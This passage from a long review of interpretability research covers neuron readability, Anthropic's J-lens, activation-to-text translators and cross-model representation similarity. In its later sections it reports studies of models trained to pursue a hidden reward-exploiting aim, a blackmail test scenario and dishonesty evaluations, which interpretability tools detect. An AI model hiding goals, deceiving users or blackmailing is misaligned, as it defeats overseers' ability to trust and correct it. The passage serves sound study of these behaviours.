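| At least half the maximum | 20 | The *Titanic* |
| The strongest fifth | 200 | Voyages, including the *Titanic*'s |
| All | 1,000 | Ships, steam engines and their period |

The neuron has one precise job under the first rule, but under the last, the *Titanic* accounts for only 2 per cent of the words and 12 per cent of the total activation. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such thresholds, on the layer and on what the observer counts as one thing. Similar idioms in two languages, for example, could count as one or two. He finds that weaker activations mostly add related things, and that among strong activations about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though he says those samples are fairly small. He included an overall score only because early reviewers felt lost without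 one.

Poor tools can also lower the figure. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated functions turned out to be predictions that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. But the correction also loosens the standard, since an observer may now explain a neuron by what comes before a word, what comes after it, or how the neuron developed. Allowing more kinds of explanation makes it more important to test each one on new text.

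### Testing the weak activations and the descriptions

If weak activations do little, it is reasonable to leave them out of a neuron's description. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which accompanies the essay and has Cammarata among its authors. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9 per cent.

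Tigges and colleagues then asked what the remaining activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped cases with similar connections into modes. A mode is therefore a role in the computation and need not match a topic. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They report that most neurons have a single mode or one with by far the largest effect, and that the rest have only a few.

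Grouping by role helps with cases that a list of topics would misjudge, since two very different passages may activate a neuron for the same purpose. It also changes the question, because a neuron with one mode may still respond to text that no person would group together. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that a short description can cover a neuron's important activations, which is more modest than the essay's title.

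A clustering method will find groups in almost any data, and SAEs can find readable features even in random networks. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that replace neurons with random directions, which are random mixtures of neurons. The modes are evidence for treating neurons as units only to the extent that neurons divide into fewer or clearer modes than these mixtures do.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had AI agents experiment on each neuron and describe it in words. A separate model then used the description in three ways:

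- It judged whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Putting these predictions in place of a switched-off neuron recovered 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

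The replacement test is the most informative, because it checks whether the description captures what the model uses. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible replacement would bring it down to 2.02. Recovering 73 per cent of that reduction would bring the error to about 2.04. In the 2023 study of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, even the best-scoring descriptions failed a test of causal accuracy. However, the new result applies only when the neuron is strongly active, which is also when it is easiest to describe.

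Distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random ones is much easier. The explanation "text about Colorado" would score well against random text even if the neuron responded only to Denver. And 95 per cent accuracy can mean many false alarms for a neuron that is rarely active. If the neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5 per cent of both the active and the inactive passages, it will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495.

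### Whether a small share is a small number

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figure from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of dense models, which use every MLP neuron for every token:

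| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its activations. With that expert counted, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 per cent.

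Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will look specialized for code because it rarely receives anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on the token it receives.

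These findings don't show that the neurons are unreadable, since a model could use 286,000 neurons with clear meanings. But even if every neuron were labeled correctly, the model's answers could still be hard to read, because explaining how the largest Gemma model chose one word could involve hundreds of thousands of labels. The findings don't address the 90 per cent figure, which inneratom-ai plan to test with a labeling study.

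### What a neuron writes

The OpenAI project described neurons by what activates them. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron's activation varies, but the vector it multiplies is always the same, so its output should be simpler than the range of texts that trigger it. They put these vectors into words using the J-lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens.

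One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. Judged by these inputs alone, the neuron looks polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention the name. The neuron's gate opens only for negative activations, so it adds −**w**, and reading **w** itself would give the opposite direction.

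Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result, from a different group using a different method, agrees well with Cammarata's view. But the two results are not interchangeable, because a neuron can be active for several unrelated reasons and still write only one thing, as the "John" neuron does. Whether "John" is one concept is also debatable, since the Gospel writer and a piece of software share little except the name. A method that reads outputs as words will tend to count them as one concept.

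Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. Earlier studies had suggested that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer, in which case a label learned in layer 10 might be useless in layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes a computation much easier to follow, because an observer can compare the outputs of early and late neurons directly.

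Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which had seemed to suggest that no single neuron carries useful information about it. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that recall involves many neurons, but found that the neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact and contribute through several paths. Switching off one path may change nothing because the others still lead to the answer. Researchers can therefore read parts of the fact from individual neurons, even though the model doesn't store it in any one place.

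In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the texts that most activate them and the words they promote, so the method needed no labeled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

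That is a respectable result compared with those for SAEs, which take far more resources to prepare and have often done worse than simple methods at similar tasks. The neurons also helped an auditor find behavior that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. Another test examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

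### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a typical transformer uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, because compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

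One of her reasons is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Measurements by inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. They all write to a stream only thousands of numbers wide, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A model could in theory correct the resulting errors, but she thinks this would probably not be worthwhile.

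Her remaining reason comes from parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into simple parts, whereas an SAE divides its activations. In the simplest form, each part reads one direction and writes another, so that a weight matrix W acts on an activation vector **x** as

W**x** = **u**₁(**v**₁ · **x**) + **u**₂(**v**₂ · **x**) + …

Here **v**₁ is the direction that the first part reads, and **u**₁ is the direction it writes. The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. For example, if an input has no component along **v**₂, removing the second part doesn't change the result. Parts that are never needed are called dead, and the others are called alive.

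Linsefors points out that when Goodfire applied a version of this method called VPD to a language model, it found fewer live parts than there are MLP neurons. If the neurons stored many more features than their number, one would expect more parts than neurons. But VPD could miss rare parts, just as SAEs missed many of the London boroughs.

A low feature count would not make single neurons readable either. Two features can each be spread across the same two neurons without compression, as in the earlier example of cats along (1, 1) and cars along (1, −1). Linsefors's argument therefore supports Cammarata's claim that superposition is the wrong explanation for what neurons do, but not his claim that most of them have one main job.

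If she is right, different parts of a model need different tools. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects this too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and another method for the residual stream. That method would look for features that occupy several dimensions, such as a representation of a rabbit in which the ears and face lie in different places within one small region of activation space.

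### What the critics dispute

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. *Media Monitor* gives three of the responses that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as they were. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand only a tiny part of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook for interpretability. International Business Times UK reports his complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

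Potts's first criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because the November studies supplied measurements and all but one came from outside Goodfire. But they did not reproduce the audit behind the 90 per cent figure, so that figure still depends on Cammarata's own preliminary work. Potts's second criticism has held up better, because even if every neuron had a label, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

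Hilton and Nanda's objections concern what people will take "readable" to mean. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about naming what a neuron detects, and the November studies add some evidence about a neuron's effects. A newspaper reader who reads that neural networks are "already clean" may reasonably think that somebody can explain why a chatbot gave a particular answer, which is much harder. Cammarata has said that some people take his claims too far. He does not present the findings as a full solution, and he regards it as an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

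The dispute could largely depend on whether the meaning of a combination of neurons is related to the meanings of its members. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs, so a model can store far more facts in combinations than in single neurons. If each neuron contributes an idea related to the fact, as Shone and Dunlap found, the labels of single neurons are a good guide to the combination. But if some combinations mean something that none of their members suggests, an observer could label every neuron correctly and still miss those meanings.

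In a forum reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to models whose architectures are secret. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with trillions of weights, including Kimi K3, so size alone does not seem to be an obstacle. Architecture might be, since his InceptionV1 experiment suggests that a few design changes can turn a last layer that almost nobody could read into one that is almost entirely legible.

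## Representations a language model can put into words

Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to single neurons, but it can also turn a whole activation vector into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who published the method in July 2026, mainly used it this way. Most of their experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results suggest that the model uses the representations behind these words to work out answers silently.

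### From an activation to a list of words

The method takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each slope measures how much one number in the final residual stream changes when one number in an earlier layer's stream changes very slightly. The researchers computed these slopes for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, including the effects on later positions in the text, and averaged them into one table J per layer. The scores for an activation vector **h** are then

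scores = U norm(J**h**)

Here "norm" rescales the vector, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token. Together, U and J give each token a direction in the earlier layer, called its J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. As an invented example, suppose the vector for "spider" is (3, −1) and the vector for "eight" is (0, 2). An activation of (2, 1) then scores 5 for "spider" and 2 for "eight", so "spider" ranks higher.

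A high score means that the activation makes the model more likely to output the word, immediately or later. The averaging separates a concept from its use in one context. An activation that represents spiders makes "eight" more likely in a question about legs, but it may not in a story about a haunted house. Across many texts, it still makes the model more likely to output "spider".

This differs from reading off the next predicted word. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, Neel Nanda gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but the model already retrieves it at that point because the word may be useful later.

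Two older tools are more closely tied to the model's next word. The logit lens applies U directly to an earlier layer, as if all layers used the same directions. The tuned lens learns a correction that makes its output match the model's final prediction. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens already showed "red" 38 per cent of the way through the network, and the logit lens produced meaningless fragments in the earlier layers. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the next word less accurately than the other two tools, but it is better at finding the intermediate steps that lead to that word.

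The J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next word in the last few. In between, it lists concepts that may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. They can split any activation into its closest match in the J-space and a remainder.

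### Reporting, controlling and reusing the contents

To test whether the model can report these contents, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" component with an equally strong "Rugby" component, the model answered "Rugby". This result is weak evidence by itself because the method selects directions that make the model say particular words.

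In a stronger test, the researchers found representations without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts about the same concept. They split these into their J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each part separately, for both reports and two-step questions, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in that question changes the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt.

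| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports (%) | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88 | 60 |
| J-space part of the representation | 59 | 61 |
| Remainder | 5 | 28 |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the first kind of representation and 10 to 15 per cent in the second, but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest works largely by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

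Swapping the intermediate concept, here the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model appears to use the animal before it has the number. If the J-lens vector for "spider" contained some of the answer "eight", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar order in (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, where 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers.

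The model can also change these representations on request, though imperfectly. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence and "orange" topped the J-lens list. When told to ignore a concept, it represented the concept less often than when told to think about it, but more often than when the prompt did not mention it. Merely mentioning a concept sometimes had almost as much effect as an instruction to focus on it, which weakens this evidence for control. But mentioning a concept cannot explain another result. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the list, though neither number was in the prompt.

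The clearest test of reuse applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. If the model had a separate representation of France for each question, one swap should not have changed them all. The researchers repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens misses. The evidence for reuse is therefore strong for some concepts but patchy overall.

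### What the model can do without them

In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The J-space holds fewer separate ideas than that. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared there after the model had read only the first few. The J-space seems to represent the category through many of its members.

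To find out what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words to avoid just blocking the answer. Even when they did this across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgments and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions and sonnets. Its performance on math problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps.

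Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia result. The tasks the model still did well on mostly let it choose from given options or copy from a text, while the others required it to produce the content itself. This difference could explain much of the pattern.

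Experiments that keep the information the same and change only the task avoid this problem. The researchers showed the model Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a second experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places although no character count appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the J-lens vectors that represent the count had no effect. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap changed its answer from F to S when it was asked only for the first letter of the number.

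The line count shows that neither general claim about representations holds for the whole network. When an answer depends on the count, the model represents it in a form that several tasks can use and that an observer can read as a word. For line breaking alone, the model uses a form that looks much closer to single-purpose.

People can use other methods to put at least some of the information outside the J-space into words, even if the model cannot. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, describe most of the SAE features there as concerned with syntax and bookkeeping. Conversely, at some positions the J-lens lists words that the researchers cannot make sense of, and they have not measured how often this happens.

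### Whether the result was built in

The J-lens may seem bound to find influential representations that a language model can report, because training rewards the model for predicting words and the method looks for directions that affect words. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that a workspace theory based only on what a system can report would be scientifically trivial.

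Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who also contributed to the external commentary, accept part of this objection. The J-lens should find directions with large effects, so their wide influence does not prove that they belong to one unified system. The directions could enter and affect the model's computation through many separate mechanisms. But the four researchers do not think anyone could have predicted the particular effects. A direction that only made the word "French" more likely would not lead the model to name Victor Hugo or to give "Bonjour" as the word for hello.

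Nanda gives a different reason to expect something like the J-space. A model that solves a problem in several steps without writing anything down has to store the intermediate results somewhere. If many later computations need the same result, storing it along one consistent direction is efficient. The J-space is present before the training that turns the model into an assistant, so next-word training is probably enough to produce it.

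If so, the J-space is a by-product of next-word training, and this counts against the single-purpose claim because predicting ordinary text requires a model to answer many related questions about the same people, places and events. Johnston and Fusi's small networks also developed reusable representations when they had to answer enough related questions. In the France experiment, one representation served several different computations within the model, even though naming a capital and continuing a story share the training goal of next-word prediction.

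A training experiment tested the link between what a model could say and what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to base its answers on ethical principles. They did not ask it to reflect during the later tests. On a test of whether the model would admit it had invented a software bug, training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for words such as "honestly" and "ethical" raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the vectors raised it only to 0.23, so some of the improvement did not depend on them.

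How well the findings apply to other models is less certain. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They found a weak effect on reports and had moderate success with control on request. The multilingual experiments worked, but those on arithmetic and planning rhymes did not. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, the model can combine it with "capital" without first identifying the country. Mistakes or the model's lower ability may explain the other failures. Neuronpedia offers a public version of the J-lens, so outsiders can examine open models.

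### Access to information and experience

Gurnee and colleagues borrow the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately, and people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to all of them. Philosophers call this availability "access consciousness". Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness, which concerns whether being in that state also feels like something.

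How much access tells us about experience depends on the theory one accepts. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, expect the apparent gap between the two to disappear once scientists understand access well enough. Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain, and point out that a theory designed to separate conscious from unconscious states in people could leave out something all people have, such as a living body. *J-Space*, which explains the work and includes a small reproduction on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

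In one experiment, researchers suppressed part of the J-space while the model described its own experience, and the model's language became more mechanical and detached. The same happened when it described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience in general, which a system could do whether or not it has any.

### Translating activations into sentences

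The J-lens can list only single tokens, so an observer has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. Other methods train a language model to describe activations in sentences. An activation oracle, a design from December 2025, learns to answer questions about an activation by training on examples with known answers. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) developed the natural language autoencoder, which does not need known answers. One language model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding.

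Methods that translate activations into sentences can express relations between concepts, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take much more compute and are more likely to invent things. If an activation comes from a medical conversation, for example, a translator that detects only the topic could still write a convincing account of the diagnosis. The translator's answer to a question about an activation may be a guess if it stays the same for a different activation, or if a model that sees only the conversation answers just as well.

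A version of the first check works when a model describes its own activations. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. With nothing implanted, the model's most likely word for the thought was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the prompt, it named lightning, without having said the word earlier in the reply. It named the added concept in most trials. The success rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent when they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that best relay J-space contents, but did not fall when they switched off random heads.

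These answers clearly depend on the activation. But the researchers themselves wrote the claim that the model had detected a thought, so this version of the test shows that the model can name an implanted thought, not that it can tell whether one is present. A model also can't necessarily explain its own methods. Dehaene and Naccache cite Lindsey and colleagues' finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it added them.

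Researchers can also test a method by planting something in a model and checking whether the method finds it. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its own training while hiding this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23, but never in a model without the hidden aim. The logit lens found neither word. Nanda was impressed but cautioned that such training may make a model represent its aim far more constantly than it would represent a goal it acquired naturally.

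Training a natural language autoencoder provides a check on its descriptions, since a description unrelated to the activation would not help to rebuild it. Bogdan and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and become more informative during training. But accurate rebuilding does not prove that every statement in a description is true. The model that writes the descriptions and the model that rebuilds the activations are trained together, so a phrase could come to encode something other than its ordinary meaning. Agreement with the J-lens gives some reassurance, although Nanda notes that both methods rely on the language model's word vectors and could share errors.

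### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even a correct list of concepts can mislead a reader who mistakes a concept for a plan. In the blackmail scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues also used, Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" as it read about the manager's affair, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of active concepts leaves out how they combine into propositions, which can be true or false, and what attitude the system has to each proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Attitude matters too, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge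 the first gap, noting that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are connected.

Interventions can sometimes help identify an attitude. In another experiment, the model had chosen A and learned that the result made it either happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the J-space in the happy case and words such as "switch" in the sad case, although the prompt mentioned both strategies each time. Swapping these contents reversed the model's next choice. This is good evidence that the contents worked as a plan, but the experiment allowed only two choices, and the researchers knew which strategy led to each.

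Chalmers proposes a much harder long-term aim called thought logging, in which a system records all of an AI's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A natural language autoencoder might output "the model intends to deceive the user", which has the right form for such a log. But an observer would still have to test whether the model intends to deceive the user, suspects that somebody else does, or is only reading a story about deception.

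## Whether networks' concepts match human ones

Methods that put activations into words work well only if people have words for what the network represents. That depends partly on whether the network's representations match human concepts, and partly on whether people could learn the ones that don't. Whether different networks learn the same representations is a separate question, because two networks could learn exactly the same concepts even if no person has them.

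### How to compare two networks

Researchers cannot compare two networks' activation vectors number by number, because each network has its own coordinates. Suppose one network places a cat at (1, 0), a dog at (0.96, 0.28) and a car at (0, 1), and another places them at (0, 1), (−0.28, 0.96) and (−1, 0). The vectors differ, but in both networks the dot product is 0.96 for the cat and the dog, 0.28 for the dog and the car, and 0 for the cat and the car. The similarities among the three objects are therefore the same in both networks, and most measures of similarity between networks are designed to detect this kind of match.

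One common measure counts shared neighbours. For each item in a collection, researchers find the *k* items whose vectors are closest to it in network A, and do the same in network B:

score = (number of neighbours on both lists) / *k*, averaged over all items

If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, its score is 0.3. Researchers can also use the measure to compare an image network with a language model, by giving photographs to the first and their captions to the second.

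Another method is stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned layer. If the combined network works well, the two original networks have compatible representations where they are joined.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data, for different goals, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks had representations that were more alike. Using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, they also found that better language models had representations more similar to those of image networks, even though the language models had been trained only on text.

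Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, tend to occur together, and for these the best representation **f** satisfies

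**f**(*a*) · **f**(*b*) ≈ log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant

Here P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one text, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, so both networks end up with the same dot products. Real images and texts do not correspond in this way. A photograph of an eclipse contains details that no caption mentions, and a text can express a belief in free speech, which is hard to show in a photograph.

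If the hypothesis is right, it counts against the single-purpose claim, because a representation that many kinds of training produce is not tied to one task. But Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained to do many things well, and accept that specialised systems may not converge. The two networks that draw the same skull also show that networks with identical outputs can have dissimilar representations.

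The measured agreement between language and image models was also low. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

### Translating without a dictionary

Agreement is much stronger between models that work with the same kind of data. Search engines and similar systems often use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and different models produce incompatible vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between such models without ever showing it the same text in both. It received vectors for a million passages from one model and vectors for a million different passages from the other. Training rewarded it for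 three things:

- Translated vectors should look like the second model's own vectors to a network trained to tell them apart.
- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Texts that are close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

The researchers tested the translator by translating a text's vector from one model to another and checking whether the closest of 8,192 vectors in the second model belonged to the same text. Across 20 pairings of five models, it did 82 to 100 per cent of the time. In six of the pairings, the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99 per cent of the time, so those results provide little evidence about hidden common structure. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but translated ones matched at least 82 per cent of the time.

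This is impressive evidence that these models arrange texts in similar ways, but the translator's accuracy varied. The researchers trained it on search questions and passages from Wikipedia. On medical records, its accuracy was 60 per cent for one pair of models, 8 per cent for another and 1 per cent for a third. Training was also unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result.

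Jha and colleagues showed that outsiders can use the method to recover sensitive information, such as the topic of an email, from a stolen database of vectors. The outsiders don't need the original model, because they can translate the vectors into the space of a familiar one.

### How much of the agreement is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more chance similarity when the number of examples is limited. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare (144 for two 12-layer networks, 1,600 for two 40-layer networks), and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair.

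To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the images, recalculated the score many times, and took the level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.6 and the real score is 0.7, the corrected score is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

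In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also challenged the evidence from shared neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are roughly the nearest 1 per cent, and some may be included only because nothing closer is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the shared-neighbour score for one image network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, the nearest neighbours of a car photo might be cars photographed from the same angle in an image network, but captions about the same make of car in a language model.

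*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to collection size, since the ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. Size cannot explain the whole drop, because pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the nearest 1 per cent at every size, agreement between images and text was stable. The models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

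Poor captions can also hide agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, the full ordering of distances matched only 51 to 58 per cent as well between language models and an image network as between two image networks. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that a language model will score low if it represents two captions of one scene very differently, even if it captures the scene itself well.

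In November, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) revived part of the original claim. Koepke and colleagues had reported that, among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer agreed more with image networks. With careful, detailed captions, Herbst and colleagues found that agreement had a correlation of 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Agreement between language and image models reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But these collections again had only 1,024 images, so the results do not show that the models agree on fine detail.

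Even perfect agreement would not tell us what the shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If an animal enters a certain state whenever it sees a horse, but also when it sees a cow in the dark, does that state represent only horses, or both horses and cows in the dark? Two networks could have the same state on all the same occasions, and their similarity score would still not show which of these the state represents.

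### Whether hard tasks force human concepts

Many researchers expect networks to learn human concepts. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Networks can do things that only people could do before, such as describing what is in a photograph.
2. People use concepts to do these things.
3. To do the same things, networks must have learned the same concepts.

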